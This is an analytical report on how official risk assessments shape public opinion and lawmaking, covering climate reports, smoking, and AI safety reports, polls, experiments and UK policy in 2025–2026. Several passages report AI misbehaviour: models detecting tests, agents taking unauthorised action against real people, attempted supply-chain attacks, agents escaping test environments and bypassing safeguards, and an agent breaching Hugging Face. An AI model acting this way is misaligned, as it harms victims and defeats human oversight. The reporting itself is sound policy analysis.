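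On average, people in both countries trusted the agencies most. American Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did, but usually at least as much as they trusted any other source. Republicans trusted Biden least, while Democrats often trusted him as much as the agencies. Canadian conservatives and liberals were similarly divided over Justin Trudeau, their prime minister. The differences within each party are less certain, because only about 90 Republicans rated each source on each risk, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

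Independence from industry seems to matter mainly to people on the left. The parties were closer together when the facts came from companies, but mostly because Democrats trusted the companies less. The main exception was vaccines, on which Republicans trusted the companies more than they trusted the president. In an earlier experiment, Metcalf and Nash attributed climate predictions either to the IPCC or to traders betting on the climate in a financial market. Conservatives trusted the IPCC more, although some scholars had expected them to prefer the market.

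It is less clear that an international body has an advantage over a national one. Americans trusted the two kinds of agency about equally on climate change and vaccines, but on pesticides they trusted the Food and Drug Administration more than the World Health Organization.

These findings are about trust, but people can be persuaded by information they doubt. In Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment, most people doubted the figures on scientific consensus but still shifted their views towards them.

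### Warnings from governments and from AI

Now that people ask chatbots about dangers, a government may also have to compete with AI as a source. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. They trusted disaster warnings from the government more than warnings from AI, and trusted them even more when the two agreed. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the one that warned of greater danger, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. People may have listened to the government partly because it can order an evacuation and send help. But some people in China may be reluctant to say in a survey that they distrust the government.

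Americans might not give the same answer. In a November 2025 survey of 1,501 adults by the firm Proof Strategies, 37% said they trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% said they trusted information from the US government, according to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* The question was about information in general, and people might answer differently if a hurricane were approaching.

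*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment from April 2026 in which 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to the government, scientists, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants then rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Zhang published the data and a description of the design in June, but no results. Only about 106 people saw each source's post, so even the full analysis could miss differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations between two sources. This is the only one of these experiments that directly compares a government with scientists.

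### Whom Americans trust on AI

The most detailed recent survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. It reports interviews with 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. For guidance on AI safety, people most trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Some of the people most interested in an official assessment may therefore also be among the least willing to believe it.

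Government regulators don't appear among the most trusted sources of guidance. But when the pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, national regulators were in the top three, alongside international and independent scientific organisations. People may want a regulator to make the decision but prefer to get the facts from someone else. Before that question, the pollsters had described very powerful AI systems and asked about a long list of benefits and risks, which could have made some people more supportive of oversight of any kind.

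AI has not yet become a partisan issue as climate change has, but trust in the scientists who assess it may differ by party. In a national survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans were not polarised over AI, though the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Such distrust can go along with lower concern about a risk. McLaughlin, Mewhirter and Sanders (2021), in *The belief that politics drive scientific research*, surveyed 12,037 Americans and found that those who thought politics drove science rated the risk from COVID-19 lower. But people who already thought the virus was mild may have decided that scientists who disagreed had political motives.

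### When the government changes its mind

The National Climate Assessment shows what can happen to an official report when a new government dislikes it. The law requires the US Global Change Research Program to produce an assessment every four years, and it published the fifth in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the people writing the sixth, due in 2028 (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*). It also reportedly cancelled the contract that supported the programme's coordinating office (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*). Three months later the programme's website, the main place where the public could read earlier editions, went offline.

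The administration then began replacing the assessment rather than just ending it. *NCA5 Critique Report Draft* (July 2025) called the fifth edition biased towards excessive risk and unsuitable as a basis for policy. The Energy Department's Climate Working Group (CWG) drafted a proposal to overhaul the sixth edition so that it would reject "implausible or outlier scenarios" and cover the positive as well as negative effects of change. By July 2026 the programme had a new head, Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who often criticises climate science online. Waldman (2026), in *The administration has a new climate change office*, reports that Wielicki had been asking on social media what the next edition should include.

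On 25 August 2026 the programme proposed to amend the 2023 edition. The notice, quoted in Frazin's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026), tells federal agencies not to treat the worst-case emissions scenarios as likely, as business as usual or even as "policy-relevant". According to The Daily Wire's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares for Real World Policy*, the administration argues that these scenarios began as stress tests for climate models and gradually became the future that officials planned for.

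The administration has a point that very high emissions are not the expected future, and Kopp (2026), a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*. Kopp still wants the programme to withdraw the whole amendment and settle the question in a properly reviewed sixth edition. The amendment does not seem like a neutral correction because, as Pacenza and colleagues point out, it adds no caveat to the scenario at the opposite extreme, in which emissions fall very fast. A scenario can also be useful for planning without being likely, which is why British officials write worst cases for their risk register. A group of state attorneys general also opposed the change, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*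 (2026).

Some of the dismissed authors are trying to keep producing the research that the sixth edition would have drawn on, without the government, and published their first paper in October 2026 (SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's account).

No poll seems to have measured trust in the assessment before and after the dismissals. The antibiotics experiment suggests that Democrats would trust an edition from this administration less even if the science were the same, and the science will probably be different. Some Republicans may trust it more, so average trust could stay about the same while the assessment stops being something both parties accept. Readers will have to check which administration produced a given National Climate Assessment.

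### Independent bodies or ministers

The main evidence for giving assessments to an independent body is that people of both parties respond better to an agency than to a politician, and that a government that controls an assessment can stop it or rewrite it. An international body has the further advantage that no single government can dismiss its authors, though governments help write the IPCC's summaries.

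Formal independence isn't enough to protect an assessor, and a secure source of money may protect it better than a balanced board. The Office of Technology Assessment answered to both parties in Congress but still closed when it lost its budget. The National Academies could defend the science behind the endangerment finding in 2025 because they paid for the review themselves.

The case for making a minister responsible for a risk assessment is that someone with power has to answer for it. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but deciding how much risk to accept depends partly on values, and voters can remove a minister but not a scientific panel. Burnitt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between independence and electoral accountability. The legal evidence also favours ministers. Environmental groups and scientists could argue for years that greenhouse gases were dangerous,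 but only the head of the EPA could make the finding that led to limits on car emissions. However, responsibility doesn't guarantee action, as British ministers were responsible for preparing for a pandemic and left much of the work undone.

An assessment also seems better protected when it has legal force than when the law only requires someone to write it. The law required a National Climate Assessment, but the administration could halt the sixth edition by dismissing the people writing it. Repealing the endangerment finding, which had legal force, took far more work.

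It may be best to have independent scientists assess the risk and a minister respond in public. Surgeon General Luther Terry did something similar with the 1964 report on smoking. He left the verdict to a committee that neither side could easily call biased, but published the report in his office's name. In Britain, the Climate Change Act 2008 requires an independent committee to report to Parliament every year on the government's progress on climate policy, and the government must reply. None of the experiments tested an arrangement like this. A minister can still reject the advice, but has to give reasons, and the scientists' assessment stays on the record.

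## Official AI risk assessments and public opinion

The International AI Safety Report, the main international assessment of AI, already leaves the science to independent experts. Governments started it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. There is very little direct evidence on whether this or any other official report on AI has changed public opinion, but there are many polls and a few experiments with other kinds of message.

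### The two main reports

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs a team of more than 30 writers who have full control of the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to comment on drafts. The countries listed in the second edition include China, India and Britain but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment.

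Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. They treat some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, as well documented, but for others they rely on laboratory tests and theory. One of the most serious of these is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They conclude that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. Models had also become more likely to detect that they were being tested, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

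The report expresses uncertainty mostly through words and scenarios. For instance, it states that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically. The executive summary gives no probability for any of the harms. Leaving out probabilities is honest, because nobody has good data on how likely most of the harms are, but it may make the report less persuasive. In Deryugina and Shurchkov's climate experiment, exact figures worked much better than vague wording.

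The international report makes no specific policy recommendations. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, its authors mainly hope to start serious conversations among policymakers, so it would be a bit unfair to call the report a failure if the public never noticed it.

The British government wanted a wider audience for the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "improve public understanding" among the reasons for the report. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

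The Trends Report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. Success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The report is fairly careful about uncertainty, with error bars, an acknowledgment that it may underestimate what models can do, and a warning that it "should not be read as a forecast".

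The report covers what AI can do rather than how likely or serious any harm is, so readers have to judge for themselves how much danger the 60% figure implies. The AI Security Institute also says there is no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, so the report could alarm one reader and reassure another. Some of its figures have also dated quickly. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, the institute had found that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

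Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people have heard of either report, and no one seems to have published a count of the press coverage. Some specialist outlets covered the international report, including the German technology site heise online, in *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The British report came out a week before Christmas, which probably reduced the attention it got.

If 10% of adults heard of one of these reports and worry rose by 5 points among them, worry would rise by half a point nationally. A pollster would need to interview about 157,000 people before publication and another 157,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

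### How opinion has moved

It's hard to say how far opinion on AI has moved. According to Our World in Data, most surveys on AI are one-offs, and long series with the same question are rare. One of the cleaner comparisons comes from Australia, where 64% of people said in the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

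According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. The first edition of the international report therefore came out while attitudes were improving. If the report alarmed Americans, the effect was too small to stop the improvement. In October 2025, between the two editions, the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

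British polls from the same period mostly show widespread worry, but their questions cover different topics. *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank* (Milmo, 2025) reported in September that 38% of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. That December, the month of the Trends Report, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned.

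King's College London surveyed people about AI and jobs in April 2026, two months after the second international report. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates. Nearly six in ten agreed with a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

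The 38%, 75% and 70% figures don't show a trend, because they come from questions about different subjects, namely the economy, human survival and jobs. Better evidence of a rise comes from pollsters who compared their own results over time. In July 2026 the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that British adults increasingly thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In September Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain. The same month, after a week with several warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry.

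Many people use AI despite worrying about it. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons were still using it every week. But the King's College London report *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% deliberately limit their use, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security.

### Why the polls can't identify a cause

Events in September 2026 illustrate the problem. On 10 September YouGov asked Britons whether it was realistic that AI could end all human life, so extinction was in the news. Some time between late July and late September, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. On 22 September the prime minister discussed AI in a speech at the United Nations, according to the institute's *Towards technical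 best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Six days later the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models.

Any of these, or the labour market, could have raised concern. The Work Foundation found that 54% of British adults were worried about employment in general, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier. Nobody asked the same questions often enough to show whether concern rose before the institute's disclosures, after them or steadily throughout the year.

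Even weekly polls would leave two further problems. First, official AI reports largely describe models and incidents that people also hear about from companies and journalists, so a poll can't separate the effect of a report from the effect of the news it is based on. Second, pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news. YouGov ran its September article because of that week's warnings, and if pollsters mostly measure worry in alarming weeks, they may find more of it than usual.

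Opinion turned against AI in both Australia and the United States, where few people can have read anything by Britain's AI Security Institute. This is weak evidence that a shared cause, such as more capable AI or fear for jobs, is a more likely explanation than any single British report. The international report could in principle be a shared cause, but Americans were warming to AI when its first edition appeared.

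### Experiments with other messages

Randomised experiments avoid these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest on AI risk. It tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, recruited 10,800 people online, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines differed in content but not in style.

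The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases were modest but clearly more than chance. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

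This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines can change beliefs about AI, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about the later steps towards a law, because Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and about a petition, but their article reports only how people judged AI's risks and benefits. The group without headlines is also an imperfect comparison, because some of the effect could come from spending a minute thinking about AI.

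*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also can't show whether warnings distract institutions. The International AI Safety Report is arguably a small example of such distraction. Its first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the second dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because a United Nations panel covers the broader ones. Yet loss of privacy is one of the harms the public expects most. In a June 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), 77% of British adults named the use of personal data without consent as a negative effect of AI.

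At least one experiment has reduced support for regulation, the opposite of what people who write warnings usually want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American participants a positive message about AI's effect on the environment. The message made them more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This matters for reports like the institute's because readers could easily take the finding that models outperform scientists with doctorates as good news.

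Knowing more about official action doesn't necessarily increase support for it either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found in survey answers that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules. But this awareness did not lead directly to support for legal requirements, which depended more on whether people thought the existing rules went far enough. The analysis can't establish causes, but its findings fit those of the climate experiments, in which information changed beliefs more than policy views.

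A newer American experiment may help, but Bottan and Preuss (2026) have not posted results. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, they registered a plan to show 1,500 people videos about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, and then ask about AI regulation and other policies.

### Did the prominent warnings fail?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who themselves want the public to demand AI regulation, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have received plenty of attention but mobilised hardly anyone. Since 2023, leading scientists and company heads have signed a statement on the risk of extinction, campaigners have called for a pause in AI development, and governments have met at Bletchley Park. Yet internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025,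 when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. An obvious objection is that The Day After, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

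An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average, so the ranking is probably fairly precise for these messages.

But a ranking can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Some message will come first and another last whether all 18 work or none do. There was no comparison group, and Graham and Coppock found that people are poor judges of what persuades them. Hoes and Gilardi's results show that headlines about extinction do change beliefs, though people can come to think a catastrophe is more likely and still do nothing about it.

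Polls from 2026 support part of the argument. AI was still a low priority for American voters in the middle of the year. In Britain, the issues people named most often in August 2025 were the cost of living, the health service and the economy (ONS, 2025), and the same three led in June 2026 with nearly the same figures.

The polls count more strongly against the claim that concrete harms would do better. By April 2026, seven in ten Britons were already worried about AI's economic impact, and King's College London (2026) found parents much more likely to be worried than excited about it. These worries are close to the themes that did best in the message test. If they easily made AI a major political issue, we would expect some sign of it by June. The polls may not capture this effect, because someone who fears losing their job to AI may name the economy as the main issue. Trippenbach and colleagues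 think that many people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives, which fits this explanation.

The rise in worry that YouGov reported in September counts slightly against the idea that people tune out talk of extinction. But we don't know which warnings people had noticed, so the rise is weak evidence for either side. None of these polls measures mobilisation, by which Trippenbach and colleagues mean signing petitions or writing to representatives.

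### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have used text from an official AI assessment. Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines, and Zhang's Chinese experiment attributed a mock social media post to the government. The gap is strange because anyone can quote the reports, and the experiment would be cheap compared with testing AI systems.

Researchers could divide people at random into four groups and give each a passage of about 200 words:

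- The control group would read the International AI Safety Report's neutral explanation of how AI systems work, so that everyone spends the same time thinking about AI.
- Another group would read the passage on loss of control, with the report and the governments behind it named.
- Another would read the same passage on loss of control with no source.
- The last group would read the passage on jobs, with the report and the governments named.

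Right after people read a passage, researchers could ask about their beliefs, their concern and their views on specific policies, and offer to send a message to each person's representative. If the passage on loss of control raised concern much more when its source was named, that would be evidence that official status adds to its effect. If the passage on jobs increased policy support more than the one on loss of control did, Trippenbach and colleagues would have much better evidence than a ranking.

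Researchers should measure salience a month later, because people who have just read about AI will have it in mind. The survey should ask about the country's biggest problems before it mentions AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, the survey would need about 1,570 people in each. If participants dropped out at the rate they did in Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment, researchers would have to start with about 11,000 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

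Researchers would still need to know how many people come across such reports outside an experiment. A pollster could find out by adding one question to an ordinary survey.

### How AI compares with smoking

AI lacks several of the features that made smoking a good subject for an official warning. Bengio and colleagues have to cover fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, job losses and loss of control, with very different evidence for each, rather than one product and one disease. An official figure for what AI can do may also be out of date within months, while the finding that smoking causes lung cancer stayed true.

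A smoker could quit, but someone who believes an AI report and uses chatbots less can still become the victim of a criminal who uses AI or lose their job to it. In this way, AI is more like climate change than smoking.

Tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous, which gave the 1964 Surgeon General's report a dispute to settle, whereas heads of AI companies have signed warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Three-quarters of Britons are already concerned that AI could threaten humanity, so a report on AI has less room to raise concern than the Surgeon General had to raise belief in the dangers of smoking. It might do more to help people tell which dangers are more likely, though that would be hard without probabilities.

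Luther Terry's rule against people who had taken a public position would have excluded Bengio, who published an article on managing extreme AI risks before the first full edition came out. A similar rule today would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject, and the wide panel of reviewers is partly a substitute for it. But critics can still easily object that Bengio had already taken a position, an objection Terry took care to avoid.

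Unlike climate change, AI does not yet polarise Americans, so a report on it could still reach both parties without an immediate partisan reaction. But British voters already differ by party on at least one AI policy. In a YouGov poll from around May 2026, 47% of Britons supported a tax on AI and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among past Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters, but 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among Reform UK supporters.

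## Official AI risk assessments and legislatures

An official report on AI can influence ministers and legislators even if few voters have heard of it. In the most direct recent example, on 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute to the Liaison Committee, a group of members of Parliament (MPs) who chair other House of Commons committees. The same day he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control.

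### What the institute wrote and what people heard

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the day before, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but said that at the extreme it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they again stressed their uncertainty. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and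 that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute was just as careful in its *Technical primer* on the subject, published the day Burnham spoke. It explained that people at AI companies still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Some of this caution disappeared within hours. After quoting the passage on recursive self-improvement, Burnham told the committee that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), this is his own comment, but a Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed it to the institute. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and left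 out the directors' uncertainty. Summaries and news stories about IPCC reports mostly changed the emphasis, but here a reader could think that the government's own experts had reached a conclusion that was the prime minister's.

Burnham will chair the new Cabinet committee. Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He proposed four principles, none of which binds companies yet. The first three are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

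### Why Burnham acted when he did

The letter came at the end of the weekend after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The attack happened on Friday 27 November, and officials took services offline as a precaution. Burnham told the committee that the attack's speed and nature showed that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On the Saturday he had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, how concerned they were about the pace of progress.

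AI had also been rising up the political agenda for months. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly this had happened since he took office in July. *Ed Davey calls for AI 'pause' as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (Alencar, 2026) reported in September that the Liberal Democrat leader wanted a pause in AI development and a global agency to prevent reckless work on it. The government's Budget had put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

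The letter can't explain the G20 plan, because Burnham had announced the plan more than two months earlier. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham told reporters on the eve of the United Nations General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI, partly because of the institute's expertise. He said that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again. In November he added the compact's name and its four principles.

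The cyberattack is the obvious reason for some of Burnham's other announcements, such as an investigation into its cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. But it is a poor explanation for a Cabinet committee on AI and a demand that humans stay in control of it. Criminals' use of AI tools is not much evidence that AI will soon improve itself without human direction, so that idea must have come from the institute, the companies or the wider debate. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, had raised it in his question just before Burnham quoted the letter.

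It's harder to separate the institute's influence from that of the heads of AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had formed his view from conversations with both. But the letter had an advantage over a phone call with Amodei because Burnham could quote it. If he had relied on the head of an AI company, critics could have said that the company was advertising how powerful its product was.

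The timing suggests that the letter was at least partly a way for Burnham to announce a decision he had already made. He asked the institute to publish it, and the government's website posted it about ten minutes after the press release. He told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and that conversations since September had pointed towards a change in the government's position. Officials could hardly have done all that between Sunday and Monday afternoon.

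However, the institute may have given some of that advice. It is part of the government and shares unpublished results with ministers. If its staff had been briefing Burnham since July, they could have had a large influence on him even if this letter had almost none. Carol Weiss's idea of slow influence fits this case rather well, but it is the hardest explanation to test. The government's internal papers could show whether officials had drafted the plan for a Cabinet committee before 27 November, in which case neither the attack nor the letter can have prompted it.

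### What has followed

So far the main result has been diplomacy. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

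An agreement will be difficult. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and very tight deadlines. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

The only bill in his announcement, on cyber security, would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In response to an attack on a government department, the government promised a modest amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether its own services should follow the new rules. MPs have therefore not had to take a position on a law that follows from the institute's warning.

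### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November, eleven days before the date on the letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that the most capable AI models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The institute's directors told Burnham something similar, but they said "could" and expressed uncertainty. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so the worry isn't confined to one party.

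The committee had begun its inquiry on 13 October, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told members they had left over safety concerns. Members then questioned representatives of four AI companies and finally heard from the institute and senior officials. The committee cites answers from early in the inquiry for its claim that AI is outpacing efforts to manage its risks, so the claim probably rests more on the former employees' evidence than on the institute's. It also cites the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

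The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations for each. The committee's summary doesn't link every recommendation to specific evidence, but the reasons for many are fairly clear. It mentions recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents probably prompted the calls for better containment, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt the use of a model. The former employees' evidence most likely prompted the section on protecting whistleblowers. The growing number of Chinese models that anyone can download helps explain why the committee wants stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed.

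The institute matters most to the recommendations on legal access to models and independent checks of companies' safety claims, but these are based mainly on the powers it lacks and hardly at all on its test results. The other gaps concern which risks society should accept, what evidence companies should produce before a release, and who pays for harm. A committee could have made most of these recommendations without reading any of the institute's reports.

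Findings and incidents overlap somewhat. The institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action during its own testing, and members could have been responding to this when they wrote about agents escaping from tests. Still, they seem to have found it more useful to describe what an AI system had done than to cite the institute's estimates of what AI systems can do.

By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within about two months. Its reply, due in January 2027, will be a better test of the institute's influence than Burnham's speech, because ministers will have to say whether they accept a legal right of access to models.

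### What a count of mentions would find

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often British legislators refer to the institute or to the International AI Safety Report. A simple count would be misleading anyway, because many of the references come from ministers. In January 2025 the technology secretary sent the first edition of the international report to Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, which set out the institute's work, cited the same report. These references show only that the government was publicising its own assessments.

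Other mentions are complaints. In a January debate in the House of Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones criticised the government for renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which he thought muddled two different ideas. A computer search for the institute's name would count his criticism as a reference to its work.

A count would also miss MPs who learn about an assessment from someone else's summary. The House of Commons Library, which provides MPs with impartial research, published the briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) on 12 October, the day before the business committee's hearing. It explained the main risks and noted that people disagree about how likely they are. An MP who read the briefing might repeat one of the institute's findings without knowing where it came from.

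Researchers could get better evidence from the public record of debates. They could leave out ministers, separate remarks that praise or criticise the institute from those that use its findings, and check what each remaining member had previously said about AI regulation. A change of position soon after a report, especially by a sceptic, would be the best sign of influence.

### The Hugging Face breach

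In July 2026 an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Legislators in both Britain and the United States have cited the incident, which did not come from either government. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about it. In the letter, published by UK Parliament, the chair asked whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

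That was twelve weeks before the institute's directors wrote to Burnham. The breach gave MPs a concrete reason to ask ministers whether relying on companies' promises was enough. British legislators were already looking at AI regulation when it happened. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published ten days after the letter, was well under way by then and dealt mostly with matters such as discrimination and privacy.

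Members of the US House of Representatives launched a caucus on AI safety on 19 November 2026, the day after the British committee's report came out. They cited the Hugging Face breach and a later disclosure by Anthropic. Neither is an official risk assessment, although the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its counterpart to the British institute. Members may well have read official reports too, but a breach at a named company is easier to explain to voters than a test score, and legislators can discuss something that has already happened without defending anyone's method of estimating risk.

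The breach looks like a focusing event, which fits the view that events do more than reports to prompt legislators to act. The evidence is still limited. A caucus is an informal group that can't pass a law, and joining one commits a member to about as little as cosponsoring a popular bill. Writing a letter to a minister takes even less commitment. The breach clearly gave people something to cite, but it's too early to say whether it will change any votes.

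### California's commissioned report

The link between an official report and a law is much clearer in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI was heading. The same day he announced that leading experts would help the state develop such rules.

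*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, led the group that wrote it. The report concentrates on how a government could find out what is going on inside AI companies. One of its historical examples is tobacco, where companies knew much more about the danger than they told the public. The report does not try to calculate how likely a disaster is, or argue for or against any particular bill.

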